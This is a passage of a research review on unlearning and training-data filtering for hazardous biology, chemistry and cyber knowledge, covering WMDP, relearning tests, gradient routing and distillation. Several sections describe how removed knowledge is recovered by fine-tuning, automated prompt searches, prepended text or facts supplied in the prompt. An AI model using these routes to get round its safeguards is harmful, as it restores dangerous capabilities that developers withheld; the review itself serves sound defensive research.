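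Deeb and Roger ran a simple version of this control for their invented birth years by giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of them. Its accuracy on the birth years left out of the retraining never exceeded 31.2%. For composed knowledge, the control is harder to build because the control model must have learned all the parts. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained come close, since they had learned pairs of invented facts from separate documents but could not combine them without writing out the steps. Researchers could retrain such a model on some of the combined answers and measure how easily it learns the rest. For real hazardous knowledge, the nearest available control may be a model whose developer filtered the training data.

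Other test designs make new learning less likely, though they don't rule it out. In the MMLU version of their test, Deeb and Roger retrained on some subjects and tested on another, so rules specific to the retraining subjects were of little use. A test of composed knowledge could likewise retrain on citizenship and continents, then ask about companies and the countries where they are headquartered. A model might still learn a general habit of combining two facts, but it could not just reuse the rule about citizenship.

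Retraining on unrelated text, as Łucki and colleagues did, can give stronger evidence that an ability survived unlearning. If a model can sort guests again after training on text that involves no sorting, people or countries, it is unlikely to have learned how from that text. A failure to recover would be weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because unrelated text is less effective at bringing knowledge back. With either kind of retraining, the tester would also have to check whether the model answers immediately or writes out the steps.

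None of these relearning studies applied such a control to composed knowledge, so they can't show whether it survives unlearning better than single facts do. With the older methods, chains could hardly recover much better than single facts, because retraining brings back most single facts. A larger difference is possible with KUnBR and the combination with MCU, because most single facts stay suppressed after retraining. Their developers have tested that resistance on separate multiple-choice questions, not on chains built from the same facts.

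## Unlearning dual-use capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Many relearning tests use questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a standard benchmark for the removal of hazardous knowledge. Claims that unlearning makes a model safer therefore often depend on what these questions measure. But answering a four-option question is very different from guiding someone through a harmful task.

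### What WMDP measures

The version of the WMDP benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024 has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A longer version has 4,157, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The dataset cost more than $200,000 to develop.

Li and colleagues started from threat models, which divide an attack into stages from planning to use. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions that someone working through those stages might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

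Truly hazardous questions would themselves help attackers, so the questions instead test knowledge of precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material. If the secret were the recipe for a bakery's best-selling cake, a precursor question might ask about the experiments that led to the cake, a neighbour question about a similar cake, and a component question about the icing.

The component questions are based on the assumption that a model that knows less about the parts of something harmful will be less able to help build the whole. To protect legitimate users, Li and colleagues chose parts with mainly offensive uses. A developer can do the same only when such parts exist.

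The team dropped any question that experts considered sensitive. Two more experts then judged every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the dataset against US export controls. The team kept 122 rejected biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for more sensitive facts. The private test also consisted of questions, so it could not show what the models were able to do, although Li and colleagues present the result as evidence that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use.

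WMDP tests some reasoning. In the longer version, 1,090 of the cybersecurity questions fall into categories that require interpreting code or network data. Answering one may take several steps, but the answer is a single letter, and the model never has to make a plan, act on it and recover from mistakes. A lower cybersecurity score could also mean that the model has become worse at reading code, a skill defenders need as much as attackers do.

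### Low scores and lost abilities

A model with a low WMDP score may still be able to help with malicious use, although Li and colleagues argue that it probably lacks the knowledge to do so. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop helping people bake bread, and unlearning reduces its score on a quiz about flour, yeast and oven temperatures to the level of guessing. The model might still write a usable recipe. Unlearning may have disrupted its quiz answers more than its recipe writing, or the quiz may have missed the most important facts. The model could also work out a missing fact from others, or read it in a cookbook that the user supplies.

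A procedure can also be harder than a quiz because the model must get every step right, so even partial forgetting could make it much less reliable at long procedures. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 35% of the time. If unlearning lowers the figure for each step to 70%, the model completes the task less than 3% of the time.

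That calculation assumes one attempt at each step. If each attempt still has a 70% chance of success, but the model can tell when a step has failed and try it up to three times, its chance of finishing rises from 3% to about 76%. Much computer code can be tested quickly and cheaply, while laboratory work usually takes longer to show whether a step has failed. The same loss of knowledge might therefore hinder a model less in cybersecurity than in biology.

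Evaluators have added longer tests for these reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with chat-based questions, moved on to security puzzles and now also runs multi-step simulations of attacks, according to its account reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, use up to 100 million tokens in these simulations. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, which a multiple-choice test could not have shown.

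In biology, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists parts of WMDP among the tests that developers use. It describes a different test, on practical virology problems, as substantially more informative. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on that test's questions in their own specialties.

None of this proves that a model with a low WMDP score can still carry out a hazardous procedure. Li and colleagues tested their unlearned models on answering questions and general conversation, but not on long practical tasks.

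### Capabilities built from harmless parts

In their 2025 review, Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning a capability differs from unlearning a fact because a capability is more spread out in the model's weights. They describe knowledge as typically localized, whereas a capability arises when many pieces of knowledge interact, sometimes across different fields. These pieces can all be harmless. They suggest, for example, that a model might reconstruct a security exploit from basic programming concepts, or replace an unlearned chemical synthesis route with another.

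On this view, the hardest abilities to remove are those a model didn't learn from any particular document, such as one that developed from its language skill, reasoning and general science knowledge. Removal can also weaken a model's defensive skills. A model that no longer understands a type of security flaw may write code that contains it.

This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and some parts are more convincing than others. The contrast between localized facts and distributed capabilities is too sharp, since even a single fact can depend on components in many layers. A model can rebuild a lost capability only if it still has enough of the pieces and can combine them. Research on two-hop questions shows that models sometimes have both facts needed for an answer but can't combine them without writing out the steps.

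Some practical details can't be deduced. A potter who understands the chemistry of glazes may still need several test firings to find the temperature at which a particular glaze turns red, and a model that has lost that temperature can't recover it by reasoning from general chemistry. A program's behavior, however, follows largely from its code, which the model can read. The argument that capabilities built from related concepts are hard to unlearn is therefore probably stronger for cybersecurity than for laboratory work.

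A related objection concerns compositional generalization, a model's ability to combine in new ways what it has learned. As the example of the invented family showed, securely removing a fact C that follows from facts A and B means removing A or B too. A developer who wants to keep both would have to block this one inference and allow all others, because a model that couldn't draw inferences at all would be almost useless. But training tends to find simple solutions, and "combine any facts except these two" is a more complicated rule than "combine any facts". The model may therefore learn a narrow exception that a rephrased request gets around, or a broad one that damages other inferences. If so, unlearning should work best on isolated facts and get harder as models become better at combining what they know.

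Researchers still need to test whether exceptions to composed knowledge will be either too shallow or too broad, as predicted. Models learn exceptions when developers train them to refuse certain requests, although people often find ways around these exceptions. The objection is also weaker when A and B make C only somewhat more likely, as with many real-world inferences.

Yoon and colleagues, in their position paper on the word "unlearning", raise the opposite problem. They use "derived capability" to mean an ability that a model gained at least partly from the forget set and can apply beyond the examples in it. Suppose a company trains a model on worked maths solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If the model refuses the original problems but is still better at new ones because of that training, the data still influences it. Yoon and colleagues therefore want researchers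 to test unlearned models on new tasks and compare them with a model trained without the data.

Meeting the retraining standard may not be enough for a safety developer, because a model might learn a capability from the remaining data, just as it might infer a fact from other facts. For example, a model that had correctly unlearned a collection of travel guides could still plan complicated rail journeys if timetables and maps were enough to learn that skill from.

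### What suppression can still achieve

Suppression can still be useful. Yoon and colleagues accept that stopping a model from answering is often enough when the goal is only to control its output. Someone who can use a model only through a company's website can't retrain it, so they may struggle to get even knowledge that retraining would quickly restore.

In an early test, Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning with CUT, a close relative of RMU, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. Two questions are too few to show how much CUT protects a model in general, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent relearning when people have the weights.

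Suppression could be particularly useful against composed capabilities. If a model retains the separate pieces but doesn't combine them, a user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. An expert may find this easy, but a beginner may not know where to start. Suppression helps less if another model without the same restriction can do the planning.

Unlearning dual-use knowledge also makes a model less useful to people who need that knowledge for legitimate work. Li and colleagues propose giving the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. The developer would then have to verify who those users are and what they intend. The developer would also have to keep control of the full model, so this arrangement doesn't work for models that anyone can download.

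### Harmful and harmless uses of the same concept

WMDP checks general knowledge with separate benchmarks, so it can't show whether a model still handles the harmless uses of dual-use concepts. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this, with 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts. Each pair contains one harmful and one harmless use of the same concept. The most common concepts are cybersecurity, social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access or information) and disinformation.

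The harmful texts are responses by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, from an existing dataset. GPT-5 identified the concept in each one and wrote a harmless counterpart of similar length, and two graduate students supervised the work. Kale and Harris trained four models on both halves of the pairs, then used four methods to remove the harmful half. Another model rated the responses for harmfulness and helpfulness, and the main measure is

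separation = helpfulness on harmless requests − harmfulness on harmful requests

A model that always helps with harmless requests and never gives a harmful response would score 1. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
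| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless half and on refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model much less harmful but also much less helpful. RMU preserved most of the helpfulness but achieved only half the separation of a model never trained on the harmful texts. In the Qwen models, separation after RMU rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. Separation in the original models also rose, from 0.22 to 0.38, so RMU accounts for only part of the increase.

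The choice of model had more effect than the choice of method on which concepts could be separated into harmful and harmless uses. For example, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four in Llama. If some concepts were inherently harder to separate, we would expect the results to be more similar across models.

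ConceptGuard tests a goal that matters for dual-use knowledge, but it mainly measures behaviour. The original Llama model scored only 0.08 for harmfulness, perhaps because it refused requests it could have answered. Training on refusals also produced better separation than any unlearning method, and Kale and Harris point out that this doesn't test whether the capability is gone. The models had learned the harmful texts through brief extra training, which is probably easier to undo than original training. A method could separate the two halves by style, since different models wrote them. The benchmark leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as explicit bioterrorism, so its results concern moderate harms such as fraud.

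### Protecting the harmless use

One response to this overlap is to find the activations that harmless requests use and prevent unlearning from affecting them. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, does this in the attention layers. The method gives a model the harmless requests from ConceptGuard and records the input h to a weight matrix W at each token. It then finds the main directions in which these inputs lie, using enough of them to account for 95% of their total strength. If the columns of V are those directions, the protected update is

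P = I − VVᵀ
W′ = W + ΔW·P

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and ΔW is the change that unlearning would otherwise make. Any input that lies entirely along the protected directions satisfies Ph = 0, so W′h = Wh and the output stays the same. KUDA protects retained text in a similar way, but Ronchetti chooses harmless text that closely matches the hazardous subject.

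The guarantee also limits the method. If a harmful request uses only the protected directions, the update can't affect it either. The protected directions take up only 8% of the available dimensions in the edited layers, but we can't infer from this how much of the activity behind a harmful request lies in the other 92%.

Ronchetti edits only the matrices that write attention's output back into the residual stream, in the last quarter of the layers. One version calculates the edit directly, and the other trains small adapters with a form of gradient ascent on cybersecurity text. The table shows each model before and after the adapter training. The second column is the share of harmful ConceptGuard requests that the model complied with.

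| Model | Harmful requests complied with (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

All four models still answered nearly every harmless request. Qwen refused far more of the harmful ones, but its WMDP score hardly changed. SmolLM almost never refused, before or after unlearning. Granite's WMDP score fell substantially, but its general-knowledge score fell by almost twice as much. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers models towards refusals they already tend to give, rather than erasing facts. The training text supports this reading, because it covered only cybersecurity, while the harmful requests also covered subjects such as fraud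 and disinformation.

The refusals were also fairly fragile. In a separate test on Qwen, placing other text before the request raised compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%, although the original model reached 37.4% under the same conditions. WMDP accuracy didn't recover during brief retraining, but this is weak evidence of resistance to relearning, because unlearning had lowered accuracy by only about one point.

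This is one of the few experiments that change attention but not the MLPs, so it bears on the hypothesis that attention carries the links between facts. It shows that editing late attention layers can change whether a model answers without noticeably changing which facts it recognises. It doesn't show whether the edit affected the model's ability to combine facts, because neither WMDP nor a count of refusals measures that. Ronchetti didn't make the equivalent edit to MLP layers or compare the method with RMU or NPO.

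### Removing a whole skill

Skills such as programming are a useful, harmless comparison for dual-use capabilities because they also depend on many pieces of knowledge. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to make models with 2 to 70 billion parameters unlearn school maths, Python programming and reading comprehension in seven languages.

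Their more successful method, Key Space Detection, records activations in the MLP layers while a model handles examples of the unwanted skill. For each neuron, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ, then defines a range of values v:

μ − ασ < v < μ + ασ

Together, the ranges for all the neurons form a many-sided box, and α sets its size. When the activations for a new request fall inside the box, the system stops and returns "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the box contained nearly all the maths questions when α was 15, and no programming questions until α passed 20. For most tasks, performance fell by more than 80% on the unwanted skill and by less than 10% on other skills and MMLU.

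But the model still has the skill, because the method only detects requests for it. Detection works well here because a school maths problem looks very different from a request for a Python program. Two requests to find a flaw in the same code, one to fix the flaw and the other to exploit it, could produce much more similar activations.

Switching off selected neurons, an older method, was less reliable when skills overlapped. It could remove maths and keep programming, but when the researchers tried the reverse, the model produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of neurons switched off. They suspect that the two skills share neurons. Another possible explanation is that the method switched off neurons that every task needs.

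Another of their methods, Neuron Adjust, shifts each neuron's activity away from its usual pattern for the unwanted skill. It could remove English, Spanish or Hindi fairly selectively, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language. Both failures fit the explanation that skills share parts of the model. The researchers say that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it needs more detailed analysis.

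### Cyber capability in general models

Programming and cyber capability overlap in the same way, and developers of general models want to keep improving programming ability. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic's security researchers described these abilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained the model on security-related tasks.

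In its internal tests, Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn separate weaknesses into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

The company's account supports the argument that harmful capabilities can develop from useful ones, but it is weaker evidence that they can develop from harmless knowledge alone. A model that isn't trained on security tasks can still learn a great deal about security from ordinary web text. General improvements may therefore have helped the company's model use hazardous knowledge it already had.

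Anthropic tried to separate the two abilities in its next release, Opus 4.7. The announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* says that the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model is much better at programming than the previous version, Opus 4.6. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, puts its cyber capabilities at about the same level as Opus 4.6's.

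Opus 4.7's programming improved while its measured cyber capability changed little, as would be expected if Anthropic's attempt to reduce that capability partly worked. But the cyber tests may have missed an improvement, or this round of training may have happened to help other kinds of programming more. Opus 4.7 was far behind Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so that gap doesn't show whether the reduction worked. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare two versions of Opus 4.7 that differed only in the attempted reduction. The company also released the model with separate safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests.

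## Keeping the ingredients out during training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. A developer who controls the training can instead try to keep the model from learning it. This might suit composed capabilities well, because a procedure that needs ten pieces of knowledge can fail if the model lacks just one. The developer also doesn't need to know whether the model would have stored the links between those pieces in its attention or MLP layers. But at least one necessary piece has to be rare enough to remove from the training data, and the model must not be able to work it out or read it in a prompt.

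### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about hazardous biology. Their filter has two steps:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage.
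2. A small classifier reads the others and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter drops those that score above a threshold.

The strictest version skips the second step and drops every document the blocklist flags, about 8–9% of the total. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The researchers tested the models on the WMDP biology questions, after removing the ones other models could answer from the options alone. On the original set, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering helped less than circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

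The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, including school and college biology. However, the researchers left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP, so the results don't show how much legitimate knowledge of them the filter removed.

Filtering held up much better than unlearning when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as models protected by unlearning. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models but quickly undid circuit breaking. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing knowledge explains this resistance, because without removing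 any knowledge from the unfiltered model, they could make it relearn more slowly than the filtered one.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained a small classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They dropped documents above a threshold, then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so it removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

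(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology questions, did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so this is a weak test of how much a filter can remove. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and left testing its resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

Their attempts to improve the filter show how hard it is to specify what counts as harmful. A larger model, working from written instructions, was best at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless. But when the researchers used it to double-check the small classifier's choices on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained without filtering. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

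Some companies already filter the training data for their released models. OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of the training data for an open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

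### Filtering words, and the effect of scale

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole text, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Models can learn a surprising amount from fragments. For example, GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases in some of the English documents OpenAI trained it on.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaced each marked token, and training ignored the model's predictions at those points.

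The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. This measure favours token filtering, since that method never trained the model to produce medical words, but the token-filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one replied to a user with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in unrelated subjects didn't change.

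Bringing the medical knowledge back took 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after RMU, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering, but they tested models' answers to questions, whereas Rathi and Radford measured how much text a model needed to predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model.

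Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn specialist details, which filtering removes from the training data.

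This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at reconstructing what the filter removed. But the trend is in how well models predict specialist text, and a model could predict virology papers poorly and still be able to combine what it knows about neighbouring subjects. The largest models in these studies are also small by current standards.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

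Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. The paper proposes selective gradient masking, a version of gradient routing, as an alternative. The model trains on everything, but the method directs the unwanted knowledge into a few components that the developer can delete.

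Before training, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and a small share of the MLP units in each layer. If the unwanted subject is biology, training then depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

| Text | Parts of the model in use | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved parts only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved parts | Everything except the reserved parts |
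| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the weights of the reserved parts to zero. The training in the middle row matters because it teaches the rest of the model to work without those parts.

The method tolerates missing labels because the labelled text first makes the reserved parts good at the unwanted subject, and unlabelled text on that subject then mostly changes those parts too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The model read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after they deleted the reserved parts, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read about 965,000 Spanish tokens.

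They also removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same general performance, it predicted biology text worse than models whose training data excluded either the biology articles alone or those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. The method carried a penalty equivalent to 5–6% of the training compute. Relearning biology took 350 steps, compared with 50 after RMU and 325–350 after filtering. The models were too small to test on WMDP, so these results don't show whether the method removes hazardous knowledge.

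Roland and colleagues tested subjects closer to realistic dual-use ones. They added a small MLP module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updated that subject's modules, but only sometimes updated the rest of the model. In a model with 800 million parameters, switching off a subject's modules had about the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it took one training run instead of the five that filtering would have needed. The removal also held up better under fine-tuning than removal by an unlearning method.

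They scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted a subject equally well. With labels on only half the data, their model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English, so a model can reach a fairly high percentage even with the subject removed.

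These MLP modules contain no attention heads. The shared attention layers were also trained on the specialist text, yet switching off only the modules left the model about as weak on the subject as a model trained without that text. If attention had stored much of the specialist knowledge, the model should have remained noticeably better. This is some evidence against the attention hypothesis, at least for whole subjects. But the training was designed to push knowledge into the modules, so the result doesn't show where ordinary training stores it. Predicting text also doesn't specifically test whether a model can combine facts.

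*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied gradient routing to larger models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. However, it added adapters to already trained models and targeted unwanted behaviours rather than knowledge.

Neither version solves the problem of harmful capabilities built from knowledge that also has other uses. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when unwanted and useful capabilities overlap heavily, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly. A fact needed for both vaccine research and something harmful has to be stored either in the removable part of the model or in the rest of it.

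### Copying an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to test whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something has really lost it.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their predictions were nearly identical on both languages. Judged by behaviour, this is about as close to perfect unlearning as a method could get. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the difference had to come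 from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

A developer who wants to unlearn something usually has no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. In the basic version, the student starts from random weights, which makes it nearly as expensive as training a new model. Their cheaper method, UNDO, has three steps:

1. Unlearn the unwanted material with an existing method. The result is the teacher.
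2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's predictions, using ordinary unlabelled text, until its useful abilities return.

The damage follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how far to move from the old weights. With α = 0.25 and β = 0, for example, the method shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. More damage makes relearning slower but also makes the repair more expensive.

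In tests on languages and arithmetic, the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing power and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. It slowed the return of biology and cybersecurity knowledge after both unlearning methods they tested, but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar tradeoff between resistance and general ability on this test. The researchers suspect their repair step was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

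In distillation, the student can still pick up any unwanted capability that shows in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with RMU kept more of the unwanted skill than the one unlearned with the best method, and its student relearned the skill faster as a result. The same could happen with chains of facts, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. If a teacher has lost Louis Joseph's citizenship but still answers "Europe" when asked about his continent, the student may learn that answer from it.

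### Inferring what the filter removed

A model might also learn a fact that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that gave distances and directions between Paris, which they called only "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards, the models could often name the city and its country and say what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

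In other tasks, the models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, or what a function did from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead of training it on them. The researchers conclude that the models probably made the inference during training rather than when they read the question.

A model can store a conclusion that it drew during training, so removing the supporting facts afterwards may leave the conclusion in place. This complicates the idea that the model must have either memorised a surviving answer or worked it out afresh.

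These results are compatible with those of Balesni and colleagues, whose models couldn't combine two invented facts from separate documents without writing out the steps. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps a model predict every distance in its training data, so training favours that inference. But working out where Russ's spouse was born didn't help Balesni and colleagues' models predict either of the separate facts. A filtered model may therefore be more likely to infer a missing fact that explains a lot of the remaining text than a combination of facts that explains none of it.

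There are good reasons to be cautious about the Paris result. The models saw about 5,000 examples for each unknown city, many more hints than the documents left after filtering are likely to give about a rare fact. They also already knew about Paris and only had to connect it to a new name. A filter that removed all knowledge of Paris would have left them much less to connect. The researchers describe the ability as unreliable, especially when smaller models have to learn complex patterns, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

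Later work has extended the finding but has not settled how much it matters for filtering. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples. Rosati and colleagues note that even after a filter has removed every harmful document, the remaining safe text can support a harmful task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passes a filter.

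### Supplying the knowledge in a prompt

A user can also give a model the knowledge that its training left out. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M′ is the model without the unwanted knowledge and x is a question about it, they argue that the right added text c can make

M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

The argument applies equally to a model that never learned what a tiger is, since a user can still describe one to it as a big striped cat. The researchers conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They add that these filters are likely to have limits too, for example because they depend on a query's context.

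O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and asked models each one with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts.

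The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The results show that filtered models can still answer questions from a text, but the test doesn't measure whether they can rebuild a whole procedure from partial information, which the argument from Shumailov and colleagues requires. The risk is also less worrying when a search engine can find the complete answer, since the user could read it without the model's help. The model adds more when the relevant facts are scattered across many sources and someone has to select and combine them.

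Barez and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that a model trained without a dangerous capability may acquire it through online retrieval. Retrieval can also help developers who keep control of their models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without dual-use knowledge, then connecting it to a database of that knowledge for approved users only.

### Facts and skills

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering can prevent a model from learning precise scientific facts but is less reliable against general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. A model can put together an insult from words and attitudes that appear in many harmless contexts in its training data.

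Skills fall somewhere in between, and some depend heavily on facts. To write Python, for example, a model needs to know the language's syntax and common patterns, which it would struggle to invent if it had never seen them. The experiments on medicine and Korean show that developers can withhold a broad ability if the text that teaches it is easy to recognise.

Multiplication is a harder case because it can be done by repeated addition. Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction, and distillation made the lost skills much slower to relearn. The test doesn't show whether a more capable model could still multiply by writing out the additions. If it could, the developer would have removed only a faster way to multiply.

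The ability to join facts is harder still to filter out, because models learn it from nearly every kind of text. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from sorting wedding guests by continent. A filter could drop every document that says France is in Europe, but the model could still infer this from texts about France's neighbours, its time zone and its membership of the European Union. The model would also still learn to match one list against another from recipes, timetables and school exercises. If a procedure instead depends on the firing temperature of an unusual glaze, which only a few potters have written down, a filter can remove that temperature, and the model won't be able to work it out by reasoning.

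A developer therefore has to find, before training, a necessary ingredient that is both rare and hard for the model to work out. More capable models can work out more, so removing an ingredient may stop one model but not the next. If the choice turns out to be wrong, the developer has to filter out more documents and train the model again.
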